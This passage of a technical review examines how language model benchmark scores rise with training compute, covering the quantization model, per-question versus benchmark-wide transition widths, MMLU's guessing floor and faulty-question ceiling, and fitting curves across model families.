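A model that has learned the first n quanta still has higher loss wherever predicting the text requires one of the others. If the increase is the same for each missing quantum, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over all k above n, which is roughly $n^{-\alpha}$. The excess loss therefore follows a smooth power law in n, even though each newly learned quantum lowers it in a jump.

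To relate n to model size, they assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so n grows in proportion to N and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. A quantum that occurs half as often then requires twice as much text, so n grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

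Their derivation doesn't cover training compute, but a small extension does. If a developer adds just enough parameters and text to learn each further quantum, the compute needed to learn $n$ quanta grows as $n^{\alpha+2}$, and a quantum that is ten times rarer takes (α + 2)/(α + 1) more OOMs of compute. This is 1.9 OOMs with the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, and 1.7 with an α chosen to match the loss exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' data. A benchmark of instant items would be 4 OOMs wide if the skills behind them differed in frequency by a factor of 400 to 800, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A difference of that size between common and obscure knowledge is plausible.

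#### The evidence from toy data and from Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset for which the hypothesis holds by design. It has 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each, the network has to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a smooth power law in parameters, data and training steps. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether language has this structure.

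"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports the loss of seven sizes of Pythia, a public family of models, on about 10 million tokens of text. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but more typically it fell at several. The paper calls the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. Most tokens would have to be polygenic to fit the paper's theory that models learn skills in discrete steps, and it concedes that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. There was also only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

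The last test in "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for the quanta themselves, the discrete skills that models are hypothesized to learn. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and worked out how a training step on each would change the model's parameters. They then clustered tokens that called for similar changes. Many of the 400 clusters made sense, including one that collected cases of continuing a numbered sequence. If the hypothesis is right, cluster size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −(1 + α), which is −1.08 here. They measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the agreement is a weak confirmation.

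#### Smooth curves on single examples

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tracked the loss of image models on a thousand individual test images and found that in essentially all cases it fell smoothly as the models grew. A quick check on text sequences showed the same pattern. But each of these losses is itself an average, because even a 32-by-32-pixel image involves over a thousand predictions and a text sequence contains many tokens. The finding is therefore hard to reconcile with jumps that affect a whole image at once, but compatible with jumps on individual pixels or tokens.

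Baherwani and colleagues found abrupt jumps in the probability of one correct token. They tested one prompt at a time because the jump came at slightly different points in training for different prompts, so averaging across prompts would have made it look more gradual.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the quantization model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes the Domino model, which makes the two exponents equal and fits published scaling laws better, but it doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling. Both models assume discrete skills, so their disagreement over timing has no bearing on whether performance on single items improves sharply.

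### Forecasts by groups of similar difficulty

OpenAI accounted for the difficulty of individual problems when it forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the example OpenAI published, and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

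Averaging the logarithm of the pass rate, as OpenAI did, has a useful side effect. If problem i follows the Gompertz law with its own constant A_i but a shared exponent α, then the average over problems is

$$-\overline{\ln q} = \bar{A}\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where Ā is the mean of the A_i. The spread of difficulty affects only Ā, so 1.34/α gives the width of a single problem's curve, not the width of the benchmark. The price is that the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI had to leave out problems that some of its models never solved, and those are where a late, sudden jump would be most likely.

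Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. At ByteDance, they trained nine models from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, with training text in proportion to size, so the models are about 0.7 OOMs of training compute apart on average. Each model answered every question 100 times, and so did the checkpoints just before and after it, to even out noise from the most recent training data. A question's pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, show how performance on it changes with scale. They grouped questions with similar lists into clusters of at least ten.

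The clusters were tight. In a typical one, a question's pass rate differed from the cluster's average by roughly 4 to 7 points per model, so a cluster's curve is a fair stand-in for the curve of a single question. For each cluster, they fitted a Gompertz curve with an adjustable floor g and ceiling:

$$y = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$$

They fitted the curves without the 70-billion-parameter model and then predicted its scores on eight benchmarks.

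| Method | Average error (points) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, by way of loss | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| One curve per benchmark | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| One curve per cluster | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Clusters, with erratic ones left out and the total adjusted | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Splitting the questions by difficulty reduced the error by more than a quarter before any other refinement. This is good evidence that questions within one benchmark follow different curves, as assumed in the variance argument. The full method beat the single curve on six of the eight benchmarks. Some of its accuracy may come from the final adjustment, which used scores from Qwen2-72B, a finished model about as strong as the target. On the questions that Xu and colleagues extrapolated directly, without that adjustment, the average error was 1.1 points.

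Replacing the adjustable ceiling with a fixed one at 100% also raised the error from 0.5 to 4.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard and from 1.4 to 4.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The Apple curves all level off at 100%, which is another reason to distrust the upper ends of their widths.

These results don't show how abruptly success on individual questions rises with compute, because a question that went from failure to success within half an OOM could do so entirely between two of the nine models. Xu and colleagues also removed questions that no small model ever solved, because they had no data from which to predict when success would begin. On BIG-Bench Hard, only 53% of the questions fell into clusters with a predictable curve. The method assumes that the score on the other questions changes in step with the score on these. It was less accurate for a model of a different design, a mixture-of-experts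 model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its average error on that model was 3.1 points, against 4.0 for a single curve, and its largest error was 8.1 points.

### Item-response curves against compute

Designers of exams for people have a standard tool for separating the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person who answers it, called item response theory. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to training compute. The probability of success on question j is

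$$\sigma(d_j(\theta - z_j))$$

where σ is the logistic function, θ the model's ability, z_j the question's difficulty and d_j its discrimination, meaning how steeply success rises with ability. They found that θ rises about linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each question therefore has its own logistic curve in log compute, with a midpoint set by z_j and a steepness set by d_j.

One study used 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. It used five of the mixtures to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question. For the other twenty, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate a model's ability. Its forecasts of which mixture would work best at 1 billion parameters were as good as those of the usual two-step method on MMLU and the two ARC tests,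 and better on four other benchmarks.

Abilities measured on ARC-Easy also predicted the curve on ARC-Challenge. In the Apple runs, the two curves had almost the same width and started to rise about 2 OOMs apart, as one would expect if the tests require the same ability at different levels of difficulty.

The published figures are in units of ability, and converting them to OOMs would require the slope of θ, but the slope cancels when comparing the two sources of width. In ability units, the standard deviation is 1.81/d for the curve of an item with discrimination d, and 0.55 for the difficulties on ARC-Challenge. The spread of difficulty would exceed the width of the item curve only for questions with a discrimination above 3.3. At a discrimination of 1, which the simplest form of the theory assumes for every question, the spread would contribute only 8% of the total variance. Taken at face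 value, these figures suggest that the item curves are wide and the spread of difficulty is modest.

However, Truong and colleagues fitted the probability that a model assigns to the text of the right answer, adjusted for length. On a multiple-choice test, the model gets credit when this probability exceeds that of every wrong option. The score on a question can therefore jump from 0 to 1 even if the probability rises gradually over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Because this scoring makes every question's transition sharp, the sharpness isn't evidence of sudden learning, and the whole width of the accuracy curve comes from questions switching at different amounts of compute.

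### Telling sharp items from a wide spread of difficulty

A model that scores 50% on a benchmark may solve half the questions every time and the rest never, or it may solve each question half the time. A single answer per question can't distinguish these cases, but repeated sampling can. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) has a model answer each question k times and uses the share of right answers to measure how hard the question is for that model. With 100 answers per question, the standard error of that share is at most 5 percentage points.

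The share of items with intermediate pass rates then indicates how wide the items are. The next table is for a benchmark 4 OOMs wide and a model exactly at its midpoint, with logistic items and normally distributed difficulty as before.

| Item width (OOMs) | Standard deviation of midpoints (OOMs) | Questions with a pass rate between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 55% |
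| 3 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

The five benchmark curves would look nearly identical, but these shares differ widely. The sampling settings need to be chosen carefully, because a model that always gives its most likely answer has a pass rate of 0 or 100% on every question, and settings that add more randomness push pass rates towards the middle.

Testing closely spaced models gives a more direct answer. If a question goes from chance to saturation over 1 OOM of training compute, seeing the shape of that rise takes perhaps five models within that OOM, each answering the question about 100 times. The Apple runs are spaced closely enough for this. Testing twenty models on 1,000 questions would require 2 million answers, which is affordable for short questions but less so for long programs.

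One easy programming problem in the literature comes close to this standard. Hu and colleagues found success rates on it that imply a width of 2.2 or 3.3 OOMs, depending on the curve used. The Apple fit gave HumanEval as a whole a width of 7.6 OOMs. If that problem were typical, differences in difficulty between problems would account for at least four-fifths of the benchmark's variance, and the problems' own curves would account for the rest. This estimate is very rough because it combines two families of models and relies on a single problem chosen as an illustration. Still, it suggests that success on a programming problem rises gradually with compute, and that the rise occurs at different amounts of compute for different problems.

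### Benchmarks with questions of similar difficulty

When all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark's width is close to that of a single item, as in the top row of the first table. Three-digit subtraction is a good example because its questions differ only in their digits. GPT-3's scores limit its width to about 1.0 OOM, so its items can't typically be wider than that, and the standard deviation of their midpoints can't be much above 0.4 OOMs. Short sums are therefore probably narrower than the Apple benchmarks, whose median width is 7.2 OOMs, partly because their questions are more uniform. If so, a list of emergent abilities will tend to contain a disproportionate number of narrow tests, whatever the underlying skills are like. Michaud and colleagues similarly predict that scores on a BIG-Bench task should show a breakthrough if the task depends on one quantum or on several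 that models learn at about the same scale, and should improve steadily if models learn its quanta at very different scales.

Hu and colleagues reported accelerated emergence on 5 of 8 BIG-Bench tasks, but a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce the same acceleration. They fitted one curve per task because the questions were written by hand to test a single skill and might not vary in difficulty. If difficulty does vary, with every question following a Gompertz curve and the midpoints normally distributed, a few easy questions raise the average early on, when a single Gompertz curve would still be close to zero. The plot of log(−log Q) then starts out shallow and steepens as models begin to answer the harder questions. Fitting a separate curve to each of the 20 questions in a task could show whether the acceleration is real, and Hu and colleagues already had success rates for most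 of the questions from repeated sampling.

A benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty gives developers little early warning, because the average score stays near chance and then climbs over the same range of compute as a single question. It is also poor at distinguishing models outside that range. Truong and colleagues found no usable trend on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), HellaSwag or WinoGrande, and they attribute this to the uniformity of the questions. The standard deviation of difficulty on BoolQ was only 0.19, about a third of the figure for ARC-Challenge. Noise could also explain the result, since BoolQ and WinoGrande questions have only two options.

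Adding easier versions of a task helps predict performance on the harder ones, as long as both draw on the same skill. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, measured ability on the easy half alone, and predicted the curve for the hard half reasonably well. This can't work where accuracy on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions as models grow, as it does on some inverse scaling tests.

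## MMLU and the effect of guessing and faulty questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, and for years nearly every developer reported a score on it. It has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. With so many questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is only about 0.4 points. A model that scores 32.5%, a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score, is therefore easy to distinguish from one that guesses, though the exact floor and ceiling are harder to determine.

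### Scores against training compute

The scores below come from the models' developers, except GPT-3's, which comes from the paper that introduced MMLU. Compute for Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, is the 6ND estimate with about 15 trillion training tokens. Normalised accuracy assumes a ceiling of 100%.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
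| Chinchilla family, 7.1B | 2022 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | at chance | about 0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% | 0.25 |
| Gopher 280B | 2021 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 60.0% | 0.47 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.3% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2% | 0.80 |

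The table stops in 2024 because the developers of most of the strongest models since then have not published their training compute.

GPT-3 and Chinchilla differ by 24 points but by only 0.27 OOMs of compute. A logistic curve through the two would be 0.9 OOMs wide, and that width would mostly reflect two years of better training methods. Using a single model family would avoid this problem, but neither family here covers the whole range from chance to saturation, since the Chinchilla models cover only the lower part and the Llama models only the upper part. Chinchilla 70B and Llama 3.1 8B used similar amounts of compute and scored within a point of each other, so joining the families at that point gives a rough estimate.

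If the 7.1-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had a normalised accuracy between 0.01 and 0.05, the two-point calculation used for TruthfulQA gives a 10% mark between 10^22.2 and 10^22.8 FLOP, depending on the curve. Calculated from the smallest and largest Llama models, the 90% mark is between 10^26.0 and 10^26.9 FLOP, depending on the curve and on whether the ceiling is 95% or 100%. The width is therefore 3.2 to 4.7 OOMs, or about 4.

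Accuracy rises faster at the bottom than at the top. A logistic curve fitted to the Chinchilla pair is 1.7 to 2.5 OOMs wide, while one fitted to the Llama pair with a ceiling of 100% is 6.4 OOMs wide. The Gompertz curve gives closer widths of 2.7 to 3.4 OOMs for the Chinchilla pair and 5.4 OOMs for the Llama pair.

The true width for one consistent training method may be somewhat larger than 4 OOMs. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. A larger model trained with the same compute on less of the same kind of text would probably have scored higher, and the rise in score from that model to the 405-billion-parameter model would have been more gradual.

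### How a wrong floor or ceiling biases the width

The logistic calculation needs only the odds, q/(1 − q), at two points. In terms of raw accuracy these are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{accuracy}}$$

Take two invented models that are 2 OOMs apart and score 45% and 84%. The width is 4.39 × 2 divided by the difference between the logarithms of their odds:

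| Assumed floor and ceiling | Odds at 45% | Odds at 84% | Difference in log odds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 93% | 20/48 = 0.42 | 59/9 = 6.56 | 2.76 | 3.2 OOMs |
| 25% and 100% | 20/55 = 0.36 | 59/16 = 3.69 | 2.32 | 3.8 OOMs |
| 0% and 100% | 45/55 = 0.82 | 84/16 = 5.25 | 1.86 | 4.7 OOMs |

The same two scores give a width of 3.2 or 4.7 OOMs. Ignoring either guessing or faulty questions makes the transition look wider than it is. For a Gompertz curve, the three widths are 2.9, 3.6 and 4.1 OOMs.

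The bias is largest when a score is close to one of the limits. With a ceiling of 93%, a score of 84% is 9 points short, and raising the assumed ceiling by 1 point increases the estimated width by about 0.1 OOMs. If the better model had scored 90%, only 3 points short, the same change would increase it by about 0.2 OOMs. The floor has a similar effect on models that score just above it. Scores near the middle of the range are therefore the safest for estimating a width, even though scores near the limits look more informative about where the climb begins and ends.

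### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

A model can stay at 25% on MMLU because it lacks the knowledge to answer the questions or because it can't use the format. In the usual setup, the prompt contains the question and four options labelled A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. To get credit, the model has to identify the right option and connect it to its letter. Full-text scoring removes the second step by comparing the probabilities of the options' own wording, usually with an adjustment for length.

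A simple calculation shows how much the letters could matter. Suppose that the share of answers a model knows follows a logistic curve 4 OOMs wide, and that its ability to connect answers to letters follows one only 1 OOM wide with the same midpoint. If the two are independent, the normalised letter score is their product. If full-text scoring measures knowledge perfectly, the raw scores are:

| Compute relative to the midpoint | Full-text score | Letter score |
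|---|---|---|
| −1 OOM | 43.8% | 25.2% |
| −0.5 OOMs | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| +0.5 OOMs | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| +1 OOM | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| +2 OOMs | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The letter score stays near chance even when the model has already learned a quarter of the answers, then catches up within about 1 OOM of training compute. Its transition is 2.3 OOMs wide instead of 4.0. This narrowing is greater than that from exact match on sums, which could narrow a logistic transition by at most 30%.

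A problem with the answer format would also fit the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, which remained when they scored the probability of the right option. If that option is a letter, a model that can't connect answers to letters fails on this continuous score too. Scoring the same checkpoints on both the letter and the full text of the answer would settle this. If the full-text score rises well before the letter score, the format is at least partly responsible for the flat start.

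Full-text scoring may favor an option because its wording is common, and "both of the above" makes little sense unless the prompt includes the other options. Bias from wording can also shift the weakest models' scores away from chance. In the Apple runs, tiny models scored 29% on ARC-Easy, which has four options for nearly every question (about 25% by chance), and 53% on PIQA, which has two (50% by chance).

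### Probability on the wrong options

Even with full-text scoring, accuracy can stay flat while a model gets better at predicting the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this happens. The team again included Miranda and Koyejo, Schaeffer's co-authors on the earlier paper about exact match. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including each MMLU subject separately, and followed a question's score through three steps:

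1. Turn the log-probability of the right answer into a probability.
2. Divide it by the total probability of all the available options.
3. Give credit if the right answer has the largest share.

After each step, they measured how strongly the score on a single question correlated with training compute across models in one family. On ARC-Challenge, the original log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The first step can't change a rank correlation, because it keeps the models in the same order. The second step cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the third reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

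The second step makes the score hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. The probability of the right answer is the same in both cases, so forecasting it isn't enough to predict the score on the question.

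Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually both rise as compute increases, as Xia and colleagues had seen in OPT models on BIG-Bench tasks. Accuracy stays at chance until the right option becomes more probable than the wrong ones.

The Brier score, a continuous measure, did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest extrapolating the probability of every wrong option on every question to improve forecasts. They leave open whether this can work, because the probability on the wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude even when the probability on the right answer is the same.

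Part of the drop at the third step is simply a property of scores that are either 0 or 1. Imagine a question that every model below some level of compute gets wrong and every model above it gets right. Nothing could be more orderly, yet if a share s of the models is above that level, the rank correlation with compute is only about

$$\sqrt{3s(1-s)}$$

This never exceeds 0.87, and it is above 0.75 only if between a quarter and three quarters of the models get the question right. That limit doesn't explain the large drop at the second step, because the score there is still continuous.

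Average accuracy on a benchmark can also be predictable when accuracy on individual questions isn't. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out in an average, but the Apple curves, fitted directly to average accuracy, predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error of 2 points. If the shifts are similar from one model size to the next, they move or bend the curve without making it erratic.

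### Subjects and benchmarks that start late

MMLU's average score obscures large differences between subjects in how far models have progressed from chance to saturation. Krajewski and colleagues tested how well the score on each subject predicted their models' overall MMLU score. Sociology scores explained 99% of the variance and high school psychology scores nearly as much, but college chemistry scores explained only 40% and global facts scores 24%.

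Small subjects have noisy scores, but this accounts for only some of the difference, since computer security explained 97% with only 100 questions, the same number as college chemistry. Many of the weak predictors, such as college physics, abstract algebra and formal logic, require calculation or proof, so models of up to 17.6 billion parameters may still have been guessing on them. Professional law explained exactly 0%. It is the largest subject, with 1,534 questions, so noise is an unlikely reason, and either the models stayed at chance or the fit failed.

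Scores on WinoGrande also start flat. The model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* scored 50.8%, close to guessing, while the Apple curve gives 54.6% at the same compute. Going from 50.8% to 54.6% on the Apple curve takes slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute. The two projects trained on different text, which could explain a difference of that size, as could a little noise in either score.

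### How many MMLU questions are faulty

Finding MMLU's ceiling requires checking its questions for faults. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts examine 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's original source where possible and sorted the faults by type. The share of faulty questions, weighted by subject size, was 6.49%.

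It would be wrong to conclude that the ceiling is 93.5%, because a model that knows the subject can still match the answer key on many faulty questions. The last column gives a rough guess at how often it would:

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Chance of matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key gives the wrong answer | 1.42% | 0% |
| None of the options is right | 0.62% | 25% |
| More than one option is right | 1.54% | 50% |
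| The question or options are unclear | 2.91% | 25% to 100% |

Adding these to the 93.51% of sound questions gives a ceiling between 95% and 97%. For the two invented models with scores of 45% and 84%, the width would then be 3.4 to 3.6 OOMs.

The faults are very uneven across subjects:

| Subject | Faulty questions in the sample of 100 |
|---|---|
| Virology | 57 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 |
| College chemistry | 25 |
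| Professional law | 18 |
| Human sexuality | 17 |
| Formal logic | 13 |
| High school mathematics | 1 |
| Philosophy | 0 |

In virology, the answer key was wrong for 33 of the 100 questions. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines in the source, and a parsing error turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. Professional law is so large a subject that it contributes almost a third of the overall error rate of 6.49%. That contribution is estimated from only 100 questions, so the overall rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The experts also disagreed about whether some questions were faulty, which adds uncertainty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 1.0 for formal logic, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality.

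The rough guesses in the last column imply a ceiling of 50% to 62% for virology, and models' scores in that subject suggest the guesses are about right. Ten leading models of 2023 and 2024, from five developers, all scored between 55% and 60%. On the sound questions alone, the same models scored 86% to 93%. A researcher who assumed a ceiling of 100% would conclude that these models were about halfway up the curve in virology, when they were already near the top.

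Gema and colleagues also argue that faulty questions distort the ranking of models, though their evidence for this is weaker. In their main example, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to 1st in virology once they removed the faulty questions. But only 43 questions remained, and the model tied with three others at 40 right answers (93%). The models with 91% got one fewer right.

The other example can't be correct as it stands. GPT-4's score in human sexuality supposedly fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. Most of the questions are sound, so a model that got 91% right overall must have got well over 80% of the sound ones right. The drop is more likely to come from a mistake in the evaluation than from the faulty questions.

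In professional law and formal logic, models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised MMLU's answers, errors included. If so, their ceiling could be as high as 100%, and the score would no longer measure knowledge. But the result could also arise without memorisation, because most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one right option, and a model that knows the subject will often pick the one in the answer key.

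Removing faulty questions is safer than estimating a lower ceiling, because the ceiling of the remaining test should be close to 100%. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned parts of 15 popular benchmarks this way in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). Leading models still made mistakes on simple problems in the cleaned versions, including elementary-school word problems. A score that levels off below 100% therefore doesn't prove that errors in the benchmark account for the missing points.

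Finding the faulty questions took human experts, at least in 2024. When Gema and colleagues tried using four language models instead, the best method caught 84% of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones.

### When to trust a fitted ceiling

If nobody has checked the questions, a researcher can try to read the ceiling off the scores. Krajewski and colleagues did this in an appendix by adding a constant E to their law:

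$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

As compute grows, the first term approaches zero and Q approaches its ceiling, $e^{-E}$. The curve was fitted to models below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then used to predict the performance of larger ones. The fitted ceiling was 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks, and the table shows the other five. The last two columns are new calculations. They compare the width of the original curve with the width of a curve that has the fitted ceiling and meets the original curve at 10²⁰ and 3.8 × 10²² FLOP.

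| Benchmark | Fitted ceiling | Forecast error, ceiling fixed at 100% | Forecast error, ceiling fitted | Width, ceiling 100% | Width, fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.947 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points | 7.4 OOMs | 6.3 OOMs |
| HellaSwag | 0.912 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points | 4.7 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs |
| PIQA | 0.903 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points | 8.7 OOMs | 7.3 OOMs |
| WinoGrande | 0.776 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 5.9 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
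| WebQS | 0.510 | 1.7 points | 0.3 points | 10.4 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs |

The ceilings for multiple-choice tests are probably on the normalised scale, as in the main fits. If so, the ceiling for HellaSwag corresponds to a raw score of about 93%, and the one for PIQA to about 95%.

Krajewski and colleagues consider the first three ceilings meaningful and the last two unlikely to be correct, because the models used for those two fits were still far from a perfect score. A forecast can be accurate even when the ceiling is wrong. On WebQS, the forecast error fell to 0.3 points with a ceiling of 51%, which would mean that about half of the benchmark's factual questions have no answer that a model could match. The forecast was accurate because the extra constant bent the curve in the right way over the short extrapolation to the larger models.

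PIQA's fitted ceiling is also somewhat doubtful. The largest Apple model reached about 73% of the fitted ceiling on PIQA and 69% on WinoGrande, so the data support PIQA's ceiling barely better than WinoGrande's. PIQA's is more believable mainly because it implies that a few percent of the questions are faulty, which is a normal rate. The ceilings for HellaSwag and LAMBADA are much better supported, because the largest model reached 88% and 84% of them.

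A fitted ceiling is trustworthy when several models score close to it, when it barely moves if the largest models are left out of the fit, and when it matches the ceiling implied by a count of the faulty questions. Krajewski and colleagues insist on this last check and recommend examining the test itself in every case. For MMLU, the count by Gema and colleagues implies that a fit should level off between 95% and 97%. If a fit levels off at 88%, the cause is more likely a slow stretch of the curve, or a weakness that the tested models share, than the limit of the benchmark.

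## Public leaderboards and the pooling of model families

Estimating MMLU's width took two model families because neither covered the full range of scores from chance to the ceiling. Public leaderboards list hundreds or thousands of models, and researchers often fit a single curve through all of them. Pooling fills the gaps between neighbouring models. But developers get different scores from the same training compute, so the pooled curve can be wider or narrower than any single developer's curve.

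### One curve for all developers

Finnveden and Owen made early attempts at this kind of forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes these attempts as using straight lines and S-curves to extrapolate benchmark scores from pretraining loss or measures of compute.

Owen (2024) fitted logistic curves to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores from several developers' models. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best versions of Owen's fit used the same midpoint and slope for every family, and either set the floor at zero or added an adjustable offset. A floor of zero makes the compute range for a four-option test look too wide, as the worked example for MMLU showed. Ho and colleagues say Owen found benchmark scores moderately predictable, and hardest to forecast before they reach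 the steep part of the curve.

Using loss on the horizontal axis can correct for one difference between developers, the way they divide compute between parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the reducible loss as

$$L = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

This formula gives the compute an optimally divided run would need to reach the same loss. Llama 3.1 8B used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but an optimal run would need only about 3.6 × 10²³, because Meta trained this small model on so much text. The 405-billion-parameter model is much closer to the optimum. From the smallest model to the largest, the Llama 3.1 family therefore spans 1.72 OOMs of actual compute but 1.97 OOMs of optimal compute. A width measured in actual compute would be about an eighth too narrow, if the formula holds at such extreme ratios of text to parameters. The correction does not account for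 differences in data quality or architecture.

### Letting families differ in efficiency

Ruan and colleagues relate compute to a capability score, and that score to benchmark performance. They collected results on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. None of the models had further training on instructions or feedback. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of the eight scores that vary most from model to model. The first, roughly an overall average, accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together account for about 97%.

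In the simplest case, with one capability score S, the method comes down to two equations:

$$S = \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f \qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta S + \alpha$$

Here θ and ν describe the family f, and α and β describe the benchmark. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a logistic curve in log compute with a width of 4.39/(βθ_f), which depends on both the family and the benchmark. If one family gains capability half as fast per OOM as another, all its transitions are twice as wide. The ratio of two benchmarks' widths should still be the same in every family, which would be a simple check on the one-score version.

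Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, with R² above 0.9. This is limited evidence of a linear trend because most families have only three to five sizes. With three models evenly spaced in log compute, a score that stayed flat and then jumped would still give an R² of 0.75. The trend must also level off eventually, because the component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores and stops rising when the benchmarks saturate.

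Ruan and colleagues also report that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve when plotted against these capability scores, and that models weaker than Llama 2 7B were enough to predict the rise. Pooling helps here because it supplies many models in the region where a single family might have none. But the capability scores are themselves derived from benchmark scores, so a smooth curve shows that an ability improves along with other abilities. Only the straight-line relation within families connects this improvement to compute.

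Maia Polo and colleagues allow less variation. In their model, families start from different levels of skill but gain skill at the same rate from extra parameters and text. They extended Ruan and colleagues' data to 30 families and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. For each of a few underlying skills, the level in family i is

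$$a_i + b_1 \log N + b_2 \log D + b_3 \log N \log D$$

A logistic curve or a more flexible rising function then converts skills into scores. Because only $a_i$ is specific to the family, one small model is enough to estimate it. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by predicting the scores of a family's larger models from its smallest one, using slopes from other families. Their method often had lower errors than a single curve for all families, although on some benchmarks a version without the family term did nearly as well.

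The simpler version of the model also fixes the floor at the guessing rate, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to mislead. For that benchmark, Maia Polo and colleagues used the first percentile of all leaderboard scores as the floor.

The width of the transition can depend on whether a developer increases the training text along with the parameters. The skill that Maia Polo and colleagues call reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters. For a benchmark that depends only on that number, ten times the compute allows ten times the parameters if the developer trains every model size on the same text. If text grows in proportion to parameters, ten times the compute allows only about three times the parameters, and the transition is twice as wide in OOMs of compute. Pooling the two families would therefore mix two different widths, even if both developers were equally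 competent.

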